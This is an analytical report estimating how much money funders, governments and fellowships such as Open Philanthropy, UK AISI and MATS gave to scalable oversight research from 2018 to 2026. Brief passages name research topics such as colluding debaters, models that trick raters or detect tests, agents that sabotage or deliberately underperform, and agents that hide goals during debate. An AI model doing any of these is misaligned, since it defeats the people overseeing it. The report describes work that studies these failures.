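| Jaan Tallinn | announced February 2020 | $150,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | announced February 2020 | $100,000 |
| Smaller donors | announced February 2020 | $40,559 |
| Total | | $4,308,892 |

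Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of its money, both list the January 2020 grant to Ought, so adding up the two funders' records would count $1.3 million twice. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* gives the full $1,593,333, while Good Ventures' record of the same name gives $1,333,333. The $260,000 difference matches the amount that, according to Ought, came through a partnership with two other donors, Effective Giving and Ben Delo.

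The total may also be too low, because Christiano made a grant to Ought in 2018 as well, and no amount for it was found.

Only part of the $4.3 million paid for research. Every Open Philanthropy grant was for general support, and in 2018 Ought planned to hire a web developer, a research engineer, an operations manager and one more researcher. Ought described itself as a hybrid of research and product development. These donors therefore spent at most $4.3 million on amplification through Ought, and possibly much less.

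*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, lists a later grant of $5 million from the FTX Future Fund in 2022 for Ought to build Elicit, an AI research assistant. Including this grant would more than double the total, but I leave it out of the narrow count. The money was for a product, and the fund collapsed that November, when its parent company went bankrupt. The overview says recipients may never have received some of the fund's grants.

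Open Philanthropy said it made the first grant because it considered amplification important and neglected, thought Ought's plans were flexible, and trusted the judgement of Christiano, one of its technical advisers, who was excited about the work. Christiano had also proposed amplification and was helping to pay for Ought, so his opinion of the method was not independent.

Open Philanthropy also said it did not expect many academic publications and would treat any as a bonus. Counting papers would therefore miss most of what was probably the largest early charitable investment in oversight.

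No philanthropic grant for debate experiments between 2018 and 2020 has turned up. Debate research at that time took place mainly inside AI companies.

### The 2021 request for proposals

In 2021, Open Philanthropy publicly called for proposals for projects on deep learning systems, with a final deadline in January 2022. Applicants could normally ask for up to $1 million over at most two years. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* set out four research directions: measuring and forecasting risks, techniques for enhancing human feedback, interpretability, and truthful and honest AI.

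The human feedback direction was narrower than the category with almost the same name that Delaney and colleagues later used for company papers. It covered general techniques for producing good training signals where people would otherwise find this too difficult, expensive or time-consuming. A project that only made ordinary ratings cheaper could qualify, so the direction doesn't exactly match the narrow count.

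Cotra, who wrote the detailed description, illustrated the problem with raters who might stop a model from blatantly stealing money but approve a set of complicated financial contracts that amounts to theft. If they instead reject everything they don't understand, the model becomes much less useful, and a competitor that trains its model on profit alone may win.

Cotra was particularly interested in projects where non-experts tried to judge a model's legal, medical or programming answers. Researchers call this kind of scalable oversight experiment sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between the non-expert's and the expert's. The non-expert supervises the model with whatever help the method being tested provides, and the expert then checks how well the supervision worked.

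### How much of the 2022 awards went to oversight

Open Philanthropy announced the awards in April 2022. Its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) originally listed a total of $14,459,002. A later version lists $15,700,072, an increase of $1,241,070, and notes that the amount changed in March 2024.

Differences between the two recipient lists explain at least part of it. The earlier list has 24 names and the later one has 23. Surya Ganguli, Daniel Kang and David Krueger, all at universities, appear only in the later list. Four people appear only in the earlier list, and they are the only ones on it with no institution listed. Open Philanthropy may have moved the independent researchers to separate records and added some late university awards.

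The amounts would fit that explanation. The average award on the later list is about $683,000, so three new university grants of that size would add $2.05 million. Removing four individual grants averaging about $200,000 would then leave the observed increase of $1.24 million. This is only a guess, since changes to the size of other awards could produce the same total.

Seven recipients come under human feedback in both versions, although Kang replaces Gabriel Recchia in the second. If every award were the same size, their share would be:

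earlier version: 7 ÷ 24 × $14.46 million = $4.2 million

later version: 7 ÷ 23 × $15.70 million = $4.8 million

The cap of $1 million per proposal limits the seven awards to roughly $7 million combined, or about 45% of the later total of $15.7 million. The awards could have exceeded this, because Open Philanthropy was willing to consider larger requests if applicants explained them. The cap gives no useful minimum, since the other 16 recipients could have received the whole $15.7 million without exceeding it.

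These figures cover the whole human feedback direction, and the lists name people without describing their projects. One of the seven is Samuel Bowman, who led the 2022 paper on measuring progress in scalable oversight. If his award were the only one for oversight research in the narrow sense, and it was of average size, the narrow total would be about $0.7 million. A reasonable range is therefore $0.7 million to $4.8 million, and the project descriptions would settle most of the uncertainty.

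The truthful and honest AI direction had eight recipients on the later list. I count none of that work here, though some of it could also help with oversight. Open Philanthropy argued that honest models could tell their supervisors the consequences of an action. But a project that stops a chatbot from repeating common misconceptions would also fit the direction, and people can check those answers themselves.

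### Smaller grants for oversight

A few grants are much easier to classify because Open Philanthropy put "Scalable Oversight Research" in the title. Three professors received $100,000 each for theoretical and empirical work: Samet Oymak (*University of Michigan — Scalable Oversight Research*), Dimitris Papailiopoulos (*University of Wisconsin–Madison — Scalable Oversight Research*), and Jason Lee (*Princeton University — Scalable Oversight Research*).

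Open Philanthropy also gave $408,255 over two years to Modulo Research, where Recchia led sandwiching experiments. That grant also covered dataset development and capability evaluations, so only part of it went to scalable oversight. The four grants total $708,255, about the size of an average award from the 2022 round.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes small grants to individuals, paid for computing power for Akbir Khan's experiments on debate between language models. In the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Akbir Khan*, the fund managers describe him as one of the first people to get positive results from such experiments.

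The amount of Khan's grant has not been found. The median AI safety grant from the Long-Term Future Fund is $25,000, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, so Khan's grant is unlikely to affect the total much. It may have mattered more to the research than its size suggests, because an independent researcher cannot use a company's chips.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $100,000 grant to Ought is the only oversight grant identified from other philanthropies. Schmidt money helped fund OpenAI's grants and the UK-led Alignment Project, but no separate oversight grant from Schmidt Sciences was found.

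### Did funding collapse after 2022?

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) reports that Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants, excluding evaluations, fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023. It projects $10.8 million for 2024, 83% less than in 2022. Evaluations here are tests of what AI systems can do or how they behave. The author spent only a few hours sorting the grants in the funder's database.

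The author sorted most grants by title alone and says the results contain errors. This is a serious problem for oversight grants. All three Ought grants are titled "General Support", which gives no hint of amplification. The 2022 awards share a title that mentions alignment and deep learning but not human feedback. Someone sorting by title would find the three $100,000 university grants but could easily miss more than $7 million in other oversight funding.

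Part of the fall also comes from how the database dates grants. If it put all $15.7 million of the April 2022 awards in that year, they made up a quarter of the 2022 total, although many of the projects could run for two years. Dividing that sum equally between 2022 and 2023 gives:

2022: $62.1 million − $7.85 million = $54.2 million

2023: $43.4 million + $7.85 million = $51.3 million

The first year's drop then shrinks from 30% to about 5%. Other multi-year grants would need the same treatment before anyone could say how much researchers had to spend each year.

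The figure for 2024 was a projection, and it was probably too low. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found $28 million in technical grants that year, 68% of it for evaluations. But Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) put the funder's technical safety giving for 2024 at $46 million. If 68% of that also went to evaluations, other topics received $14.7 million. If none of the grants missing from the analysis were for evaluations, other topics received about $27 million.

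On those assumptions, the fall since 2022 was still large, between 57% and 76%, though the two sources may not include exactly the same grants.

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a third, much higher total for 2024 of $168 million in commitments. This includes security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting the organisations they might join) as well as technical safety. Most of the difference between this total and the earlier $10.8 million comes from the change of definition rather than from growth in funding.

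The most relevant figure for 2024 is an estimate by Transformer, a publication about AI, that Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects that year (*UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*). Transformer disclosed that Open Philanthropy is its main funder.

The $12 million and the projected $10.8 million measure different things, so the first does not confirm the second. The projection includes forecasting and fieldbuilding, which Transformer's description does not mention. Transformer gave no separate amount for oversight. If it categorized the grants correctly, Open Philanthropy gave at most $12 million for scalable oversight in 2024, and probably much less.

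### Oversight's share of philanthropic money

For the period up to 2024, the identified grants add up as follows:

Ought: $4.3 million

human feedback awards from the 2021 call: $4.2 million to $4.8 million

university grants and Modulo Research: $0.7 million

total: $9.2 million to $9.8 million

For comparison, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts all AI safety giving by Open Philanthropy at about $336 million. It also lists $53 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an estimated $32 million from the FTX Future Fund and $10 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. These come to $431 million, with some double counting because Open Philanthropy contributed to the Long-Term Future Fund. The identified oversight grants are a little over 2% of that total.

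Oversight's share was similar in 2019, though this comparison uses only one grant. The same overview cites an estimate that people and funders in the effective altruism movement spent $40 million on AI safety that year. The $1 million that Ought received in November would have been 2.5% of that.

I would treat 2% as a minimum for money related to oversight, because so much of the rest is general support. If 5% of the other $421 million paid for oversight research through grants whose titles don't mention it, that would add $21 million and raise the share to about 7%. Nobody has checked the recipients' accounts, and many organisations may not record spending by research topic.

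Even $30 million is modest for work that several large AI companies had made part of their safety plans. Philanthropists could have spent heavily on debate and amplification before 2025 only if much of the money was given as general support.

### The 2025 request for proposals

By 2025, scalable oversight was much less prominent in Open Philanthropy's plans. Its 2021 request for proposals listed better human feedback as one of four research directions. None of the 21 research areas in its early 2025 request was called scalable oversight.

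Scalable oversight appears in two of the research areas in Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*. One is control evaluations, which test whether AI systems could get around the measures meant to constrain them. The funder asks for work there "especially on scalable oversight protocols like AI debate", and marked the area as one of its eight favourites. The other area, "Reward hacking of human oversight", covers experiments on when models trick human raters into giving them scores they don't deserve. It was not among the favourites.

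Research in both areas mainly examines how oversight fails. In a control evaluation, for example, researchers might train two debaters to collude and see whether the judge notices. The result could help improve the design of debate, but the funder asked for the test. Such research belongs in the narrow count, and would also be of some use to a critic who expects debate to fail.

The lower profile does not prove that Open Philanthropy had given up on oversight. It said the list favoured subjects its grant evaluators already knew and wasn't meant to rank the most important research. It also expected to fund some projects outside the 21 areas.

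If the planned $40 million had been split equally among all the areas, these two would have received $3.8 million. This is a poor forecast, because the funder's favourite areas probably got more and only part of the control evaluations money would go to debate. Still, without a list of awards, one could reasonably attribute only a small part of the $40 million to oversight.

The funder gave far more than it had planned. Coefficient Giving reports that its technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants, and says the call for proposals contributed to the increase. The $157 million covers all its technical safety grants, not only those awarded through the call. No breakdown by research area was found.

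Oversight would have received about $3 million of the 2025 money at its earlier 2% share, or $11 million at 7%. The actual figure could be outside that range because the call for proposals encouraged a different mix of subjects from the earlier grants.

Other funders were growing more slowly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.3 million in its 2025 round, but its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that recipients had already received only $6.15 million of this. A further $8.83 million depended on recipients meeting matching conditions.

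### Resolution and the jump in 2026

In 2026, Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's new organisation. The grant was the funder's largest for AI safety to date, and was larger than all the earlier identified oversight grants combined.

The full amount is not guaranteed. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026) divides it into a base of $108 million and $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. Resolution will pass on a small part of the base to outside researchers and shared infrastructure. If those researchers publish their own grant records, a future tally could count this money twice.

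*Resolution (fka Sequent)* (2026) lists scalable oversight, including amplification and debate, as one of five research areas. The others are learning theory, game theory, "personas" (patterns in how models behave) and "heuristic arguments", which aim to explain what a model knows and estimate how often it will do something rare. Resolution expects to start with only some of the five.

An equal split across all five areas would give oversight $21.6 million of the base, or $32 million of the full grant. If Resolution began with only two areas, including oversight, an equal split of the full grant would give oversight $80 million. The lowest of these figures is more than twice the $9 million to $10 million identified up to 2024.

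The areas also overlap. Resolution wants learning theory and game theory to help predict whether training on debate will lead to the honest behaviour the mathematics describes. Most paper counts would include work on that question as oversight research, even if it were done by a game theorist funded from another part of the budget.

Resolution's grant will fund fewer years of work per dollar than the older grants did, because Resolution plans to pay well above usual non-profit salaries and to spend heavily on AI models that help with the research. Dividing the full $160 million by Resolution's target of 40 to 80 staff gives $2 million to $4 million per person over the life of the grant. In 2018, Open Philanthropy expected $525,000 and Christiano's contribution to let Ought hire up to three people and support its work for one to three years.

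The timing of grants matters as much as their size in judging whether oversight research was wasted effort. Most of the philanthropic money that can now be linked to oversight was committed recently, and researchers have had little time to spend it. Resolution's founders concede part of the critics' case about earlier work, saying that no existing non-profit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies build their most advanced models. They take this as a reason to try again on a larger scale, though a critic could argue for stopping instead.

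Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2026, up from $351 million in 2025. Resolution's full grant would be at most 16% of the 2026 total, and the part of the grant that goes to oversight would be perhaps 2% to 8% of that total.

No 2026 request for proposals devoted to scalable oversight has turned up, but Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a search for people who want to found ambitious AI safety organisations in any area. More requests may follow. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for fellows to work with the funder's technical team, lists drafting part of a future request as a possible task.

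## Grant programmes backed by AI companies and governments

AI companies and governments also pay for oversight research by outsiders, mostly through programmes with much wider aims. OpenAI ran the Superalignment Fast Grants, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, and four AI companies set up the AI Safety Fund with several charities. Together these programmes announced about $56 million in funding. Perhaps $12 million of that went to scalable oversight, but the figure could be anywhere from $1 million to $26 million because few of the funded projects have public descriptions.

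### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

OpenAI announced the Fast Grants in December 2023 as part of its Superalignment project. The programme offered $10 million to academic labs, non-profits and individual researchers, in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and included a graduate fellowship. OpenAI listed weak-to-strong generalization and scalable oversight as separate topics, but both belong in the narrow count.

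Applications closed on 18 February 2024, and OpenAI promised replies within four weeks. Searches found no list of recipients or total amount paid out. The limits on grant size would allow anywhere from five to a hundred grants. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team that year, and there may never have been a final report.

That leaves the list of topics as the main basis for an estimate. Besides the two oversight topics, OpenAI named interpretability, honesty, the faithfulness of models' written reasoning, adversarial robustness (how well a model copes with inputs designed to make it fail), and evaluations. An equal split among all seven would have given oversight two-sevenths of the money:

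2 ÷ 7 × $10 million = $2.9 million

OpenAI's top priorities were weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability and scalable oversight. If these three areas had split all the grant money equally, scalable oversight would have received $6.7 million, which is a reasonable high estimate.

The low figure assumes that the list made no difference to what people proposed. Scalable oversight would then have received 7% of the $10 million, or $0.7 million, matching its share of the AI safety papers at the three big machine-learning conferences. OpenAI probably spent more than that on oversight, since it asked for oversight by name and encouraged people who had never worked on alignment to apply. All three figures assume that OpenAI paid out the full $10 million.

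It is also unclear whose money this was. A commenter on a forum post by Yadav says, without giving a source, that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation founded by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. OpenAI called the programme a partnership with Schmidt, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who helped set it up there, publicly thanked Schmidt for the support, but neither gave a share. The claim is plausible but unconfirmed. If it is right, OpenAI contributed at most $5 million, and the rest was charitable money with a different opportunity cost.

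### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition that included Canadian research bodies, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. That was about $20 million, more than the $12 million that Transformer estimates Open Philanthropy gave to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and other new partners brought the total to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. This is less than half the £59 million budget of Safeguarded AI, a British government programme.

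UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60, or at most 7.5% of all applications. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and averaged £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects. The programme also offers cloud computing and credits for using companies' models.

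OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), a fifth of the total and enough to pay for about 12 projects of average size. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company had no influence on the selection and that its money let UK AISI fund more of the proposals that experts had already vetted.

OpenAI wanted independent researchers to explore theoretical ideas that might not fit any one organisation's plans, and to do work that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped scaling. If OpenAI never used a method it funded, that would therefore be weak evidence that the grant was wasted.

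The 60 probably include a fair amount of oversight research. UK AISI described its own alignment team's initial focus as using scalable oversight to train honest AI systems. Many of the alignment questions it published for applicants were about scalable oversight and debate. UK AISI told readers that the extra detail on these topics wasn't a sign of priority and mostly reflected what its staff and collaborators had worked on. Even so, an economist or mathematician looking for a well-specified problem would have found many in oversight.

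The call was much wider than that. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two goals: preventing AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try, and designing systems that don't try. Work on the first is largely AI control. Oversight is one way to pursue the second, alongside research on how training works and what goes on inside models. Applicants could also propose work that wasn't on the list.

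### Sorting the funded projects

The classification here is based on each project's title and public description. A project counts as narrow if it develops or tests a scalable oversight method, broad if it only improves the feedback used in training, and neither otherwise.

UK AISI links to a full list of awardees, but the list did not appear in searches. The table therefore covers only the eight projects whose descriptions were found elsewhere.

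| Project leaders | Subject | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero | An AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them | narrow (borderline) |
| Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris | Rules, incentives and information for governing AI systems | neither, or narrow on a generous reading |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | Making the results of training more predictable | neither |
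| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping | Models that can tell when they are being tested | neither |
| Zhijing Jin | Game-theoretic guarantees for groups of AI agents | neither |
| Linglong Kong | Whether corrective training can remove stubborn bad behaviour | broad (borderline) |
| Yonatan Kahn | Physics data for testing theories of how AI learns | neither |
| Bei Jiang | Estimating the risk of very rare failures | neither |

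LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, comes closest to scalable oversight in the narrow sense. One of its project's two components is a checker that resembles the prover-verifier games OpenAI published as oversight research, and LawZero wants the components to communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. But much of the project is about tracking where web data comes from and how much weight a model should give it, which could make a model more reliable without helping anyone supervise it.

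Bergemann and Morris are economists who study how to design rules for people with private information and their own interests. UK AISI's description of their project focuses on how an AI system adapts to its users and what designers should let it remember or forget, neither of which is an oversight method. However, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) cites a paper by Bergemann and colleagues on how to reward honesty and obedience when an agent's preferences and abilities are unknown. Designers of debate face much the same problem, because they need honesty to be the debaters' best strategy.

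Kong's project is harder to classify. It studies whether a small amount of further training can correct a model that has started to cheat or deceive, but it is unclear from the summary who or what would supply the corrections. If people would supply them, the project belongs in the broad count.

The other three Canadian projects (Jiang's, Jin's and Kahn's) are easier to classify because their summaries don't propose a way of checking AI output. In *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, Brooks (2026) describes Jiang's as a response to failures so rare that ordinary testing would never catch them, and calls these the cases "where oversight is weakest". The project would estimate how often such failures occur, but a supervisor would still need a way to recognise one.

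Each Canadian project gets $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The four projects would therefore cost $660,000 for one year or $1.32 million for two. The "$1M" in the headline falls between these totals.

A larger grant, for the project on test awareness, will support five full-time researchers for two years, according to the ELLIS Institute (2026), a German research institute. Their work could help oversight indirectly, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would mislead almost any supervisor. They plan to produce measurements, datasets and ways to reduce test awareness, so the project falls outside both counts.

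### From eight projects to sixty

On a generous reading, two of the eight projects count as narrow. A quarter of the £27 million would be £6.8 million, but eight projects are too few to support that figure on their own, and nobody picked them at random. UK AISI chose three to show the range of its portfolio, which would tend to spread them across subjects. The other five are in the sample because a Canadian funder and a German institute announced their own awards.

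A low estimate of oversight's share is £450,000, assuming that LawZero has the only narrow project among the 60 and received an average grant. The true share is probably higher, because many of the research questions concerned debate.

A reasonable high figure is half the fund, or £13.5 million. If 30 of the 60 projects were narrow, a random draw of eight would include two or fewer about one time in eight, so the small sample doesn't rule this out. But more than half of the 52 unclassified projects would have to be narrow.

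Staffing costs also suggest that half is too high. The ELLIS grant pays for ten researcher-years, and the programme caps grants at £1 million, so each researcher-year costs at most £100,000. At that price, £13.5 million would employ at least 67 people for two years, but the estimates for the three narrow agendas in 2025 came to between 8 and 40 full-time equivalents. Both could be right if much of the grant money goes on computing or on professors already in post, but the true share is probably well below half.

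Sorting by title has the opposite bias, because it can miss oversight work described in another field's terms. For example, a proof of how much a judge with little time can learn from two competing experts would be research on debate, even if its title used only the vocabulary of complexity theory. According to UK AISI, the successful projects include mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, and any of these could contain such work. Anyone classifying the full list would need to read the abstracts as well as the titles.

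### Payment and the missing second round

In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* described the £27 million as "available" for research and announced 60 projects in eight countries. By August UK AISI was describing more than £27 million as awarded, to more than 60 projects. Neither statement gives the amount paid to researchers so far, which may be less than the amount awarded.

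Public funders often pay slowly. UK AISI's *Grants* sets out the terms of the institute's smaller Challenge Fund, which supports research on problems such as cyber-attacks and misuse. Recipients normally get their money monthly, after doing the work and reporting on agreed milestones. The Alignment Project may have different terms. But if all its grants ran for two years from March 2026 and paid out evenly, researchers would have received about £10 million by the end of November.

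The government also said in February that a second round would open in the summer, and in March UK AISI still expected to reopen applications then. By August, applications were closed and UK AISI thought it unlikely that it would run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. Any total for the year should therefore include no money for the second round.

UK AISI gives no reason for the change on its website. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist when the project began, had by then left for Resolution (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*), though his departure may have had nothing to do with the decision. Resolution plans to make some grants of its own, so part of this outside research could continue on charitable money.

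### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with philanthropic partners, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund has a little over $10 million. Its original manager announced its own closure in June 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the same four companies, then took over management of the fund.

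The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that share more than $5 million. The calls for proposals covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of AI agents, and AI-generated content. None of these topics is an oversight method. Most of the projects match the calls closely, with titles about detecting biological threats or measuring how much AI helps people with cyber-attacks.

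One project does mention oversight in its title, the Institute for Decentralized AI's "Scalable, Decentralized Oversight for Multi-Agent Networks". The title alone doesn't make clear whether the project is about supervising AI systems that are too capable for people to judge or only about watching a large number of ordinary ones. Apollo Research's project on monitors that detect scheming AI agents is closer to AI control, so the narrow count excludes it.

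The low figure for the fund is therefore zero. The high figure is about $0.9 million, assuming that the decentralized oversight project is narrow and that one-eleventh of the entire fund went to similar work.

We found no American or EU government programme with an identifiable oversight project. The only Canadian awards that might have qualified are the four in the Alignment Project.

### How far the programme totals overstate oversight spending

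Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and oversight is one part of that. A fund with "alignment" in its name can therefore spend most of its money on other work, such as optimisers, physics data or the statistics of rare failures. The table converts pounds to dollars at about $1.34 to the pound, the rate implied by OpenAI's contribution.

| Programme | Announced | Oversight, low | Oversight, high |
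|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million | $0.7 million | $6.7 million |
| Alignment Project | $36 million | $0.6 million | $18.1 million |
| AI Safety Fund | $10 million | $0 | $0.9 million |
| Total | $56 million | $1.3 million | $25.7 million |

The full $56 million would overstate oversight spending at least twofold, and more than fortyfold if the low figures are right. The $12 million estimate counts two-sevenths of the Fast Grants, a quarter of the Alignment Project and half the high figure for the AI Safety Fund. This estimate is slightly more than the $9 million to $10 million in charitable grants identified up to 2024. The Alignment Project accounts for over two-thirds of the gap between the low and high totals, so UK AISI's list of awardees would narrow the range more than any other document.

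Schmidt helped fund all three programmes. Schmidt Sciences also runs its own AI safety programme, which had awarded more than $10 million to 27 projects by the time the Alignment Project launched. Adding Schmidt's total giving or OpenAI's £5.6 million to the three programme totals would count some money twice.

The overlap extends to individual papers such as *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which acknowledges grants from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. The paper falls outside the narrow count because it is about midtraining, a stage between a model's first large training run and its final tuning.

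## Fellowships and mentored research programmes

Some of the people doing AI safety research are fellows, who spend a few months on one project under an experienced mentor and then move on to a job, a degree or another fellowship. Headcounts of permanent staff mostly exclude them. Anthropic, for example, told applicants to its fellowship that they would work full-time with its researchers but would not officially be its employees.

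The sums below treat fellowships only as a cost, although training researchers is also a return.

### Cohorts and budgets

MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors in Berkeley and London, has the best public records. It had supported 446 fellows over four years when it advertised its summer 2026 cohort (*Apply to MATS Summer 2026*). Cohorts have grown from 63 fellows in winter 2023-24 (Drew, Kidd and Vaughan, *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 2024) to the 120 announced for summer 2026 (MATS, *Summer 2026*). An autumn 2026 cohort brought the number to three a year (*MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*).

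The Anthropic Fellows Program began in March 2025 with places for 10 to 15 people and has since taken more than 200. In the table, FTE-years are the number of fellows multiplied by the programme's length in years. A dash means no figure was found.

| Programme | Fellows | Length | Stipend | Computing budget | FTE-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | 63 | 10 weeks | $4,800 a month | costs reimbursed | 12 |
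| MATS, summer 2024 | about 90 | 10 weeks | – | – | 17 |
| MATS, summer 2025 | 98 | 10 weeks | – | – | 19 |
| MATS, winter 2026 | 87 | – | – | – | – |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 120 | 12 weeks | $15,000 in total | $12,000 in total | 28 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | – | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month | – |
| Anthropic, first cohort | 10–15 | 6 months | – | – | 5–7.5 |
| Anthropic, all cohorts | over 200 | now 4 months | $3,850 a week | about $15,000 a month | about 67 |
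| OpenAI Superalignment Fellowship | – | 1 year | $75,000 | $75,000, including other research costs | 1 per fellow |

These figures cover every research topic. Only a small part of the work was on oversight, and none of the three organisations publishes how many of its fellows worked on oversight.

### One cohort worked through

MATS (2025) lists every project in the summer 2025 cohort with the fellows' names, so readers can make that count by hand. The "Oversight & Control" track had 21 posters by 30 of the 98 fellows. Most of the posters were about catching AI agents that sabotage their work, reading models' written reasoning, or reducing reward hacking.

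Three of the projects, with five fellows in total, fit the narrow count. One fellow worked on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a program is correct. Three studied unsupervised elicitation, which tries to get true answers from a model on tasks without human labels. The fifth used weak supervisors to train stronger models that were deliberately underperforming or sabotaging the task. A generous count would add three fellows who studied models that avoid trying certain answers during training, because the same problem must be solved for debate to work.

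The research phase lasted ten weeks, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*, or about 2.3 months:

5 fellows × 2.3 months ÷ 12 = 0.96 FTE-years

Five fellows therefore did about as much work as one full-time employee does in a year. Counting the whole track as oversight research would give 5.8 FTE-years, six times as much.

To price that work, I have used the rates for summer 2026, because those for 2025 did not turn up. A stipend of $15,000 and a computing budget of $12,000 for 12 weeks are equivalent to $65,000 and $52,000 a year:

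0.96 × ($65,000 + $52,000) = about $112,000

Mentors' time is additional. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, fellows reported that their mentors spent an average of three hours a week communicating with each of them; the median was two. At the average rate, mentoring five fellows for ten weeks would take 150 hours, or 0.07 FTE-years.

That is very little time, but it may be expensive. Drew and colleagues asked mentors what size of grant they would have valued as much as the help they got from MATS's research managers. Among mentors who said this help had saved them time, the answers implied an average value of $690 per hour saved. At that rate, the 150 hours would cost $103,500, nearly as much as the fellows cost.

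I suspect $690 is too high, because the research managers not only saved time but also told mentors about problems that fellows had not raised. At an assumed $200 an hour, or about $416,000 for a full year, the mentors would cost $30,000. The five fellows and their mentors would then cost between $142,000 and $216,000, excluding housing, meals, travel, offices and the research managers' own pay.

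The mentors' hours also came more directly out of other safety research than the fellows' did. For 74% of the mentors who responded, mentoring took time from existing projects outside MATS. At most 37% of the fellows would otherwise have spent the winter on alignment research, with or without a mentor. Others would have taken classes or worked at a technology company outside the field.

### Extensions

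Many MATS fellows stay on after the main programme. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers 36 fellows who continued for four months after the winter 2023–24 cohort. They added 12 FTE-years, as much as all 63 fellows had contributed during the ten-week main programme, so counting only the main programme would leave out half the work.

Extensions have since become longer. MATS offered extensions of 6 to 12 months for summer 2026. In recent cohorts, it had accepted roughly 80% of the fellows who applied to stay. If three of the five oversight fellows in the example stayed for six months, they would add 1.5 FTE-years, for a total of about 2.5.

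### The 2026 MATS cohorts

For the winter 2026 cohort, MATS (2026) lists a talk by Lennie Wells and Joan Velja on building an empirical science of AI debate, and describes research on agents that hold back during debate to preserve hidden goals. The Oversight & Control track had 13 of the 54 posters. If the average number of fellows per poster was the same in every track, this track had about 21 of the 87 fellows, but MATS's summary is too short to show how many belong in the narrow count.

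For summer 2026 there is only a loose upper limit of 59 fellows. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, an analysis of that summer's admissions, lists 13 of the 34 research streams under "AI control & oversight". Mentors in those streams ranked 59 applicants as possible fellows. Some of these applicants will have gone onto a waiting list or joined another stream, and many of those admitted will have worked on control rather than scalable oversight.

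### Anthropic's fellows

Anthropic names scalable oversight as one of six example areas in which its mentors work. If the 200 fellows were divided equally among the six, about 33 would have worked on oversight, for a total of 11 FTE-years. If the proportion were instead 7%, which is oversight's share of safety papers at the big machine-learning conferences, 14 fellows would have worked on it, for a total of 4.7 FTE-years.

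The equal split probably gives too high an estimate. According to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, the programme now has five workstreams, and some, such as machine learning systems and economics, are not mainly about safety.

A year of an Anthropic fellow's work costs about $380,000, compared with $117,000 for a MATS fellow. The Anthropic figure consists of about $200,000 in weekly stipends and a $180,000 computing budget. At Anthropic's rates, its oversight fellows would have cost between $1.8 million and $4.2 million since the programme began, though earlier cohorts may have had different terms.

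### OpenAI's Superalignment Fellowship

OpenAI offered its Superalignment Fellowship to graduate students. The table's figure of one FTE-year per fellow is too high for any who also taught or took courses.

No figure for the number of fellows has been found. Ten fellows would have cost $1.5 million. If two-sevenths of them, the share used earlier for the Fast Grants, had worked on oversight, they would account for about three FTE-years and $430,000. The programme's $10 million already includes the fellowship money, so the fellowships add only researcher time to the overall estimate.

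Mentors' time adds very little to the total. In its advice to applicants, OpenAI promised a shared Slack workspace and said it planned to hold office hours with its researchers. It hoped to pay the computing money directly to students so that they, rather than their universities, could decide how to use it.

OpenAI hoped to continue the fellowship beyond its first year. But the company dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, three months after applications closed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*. No record of a second round was found.

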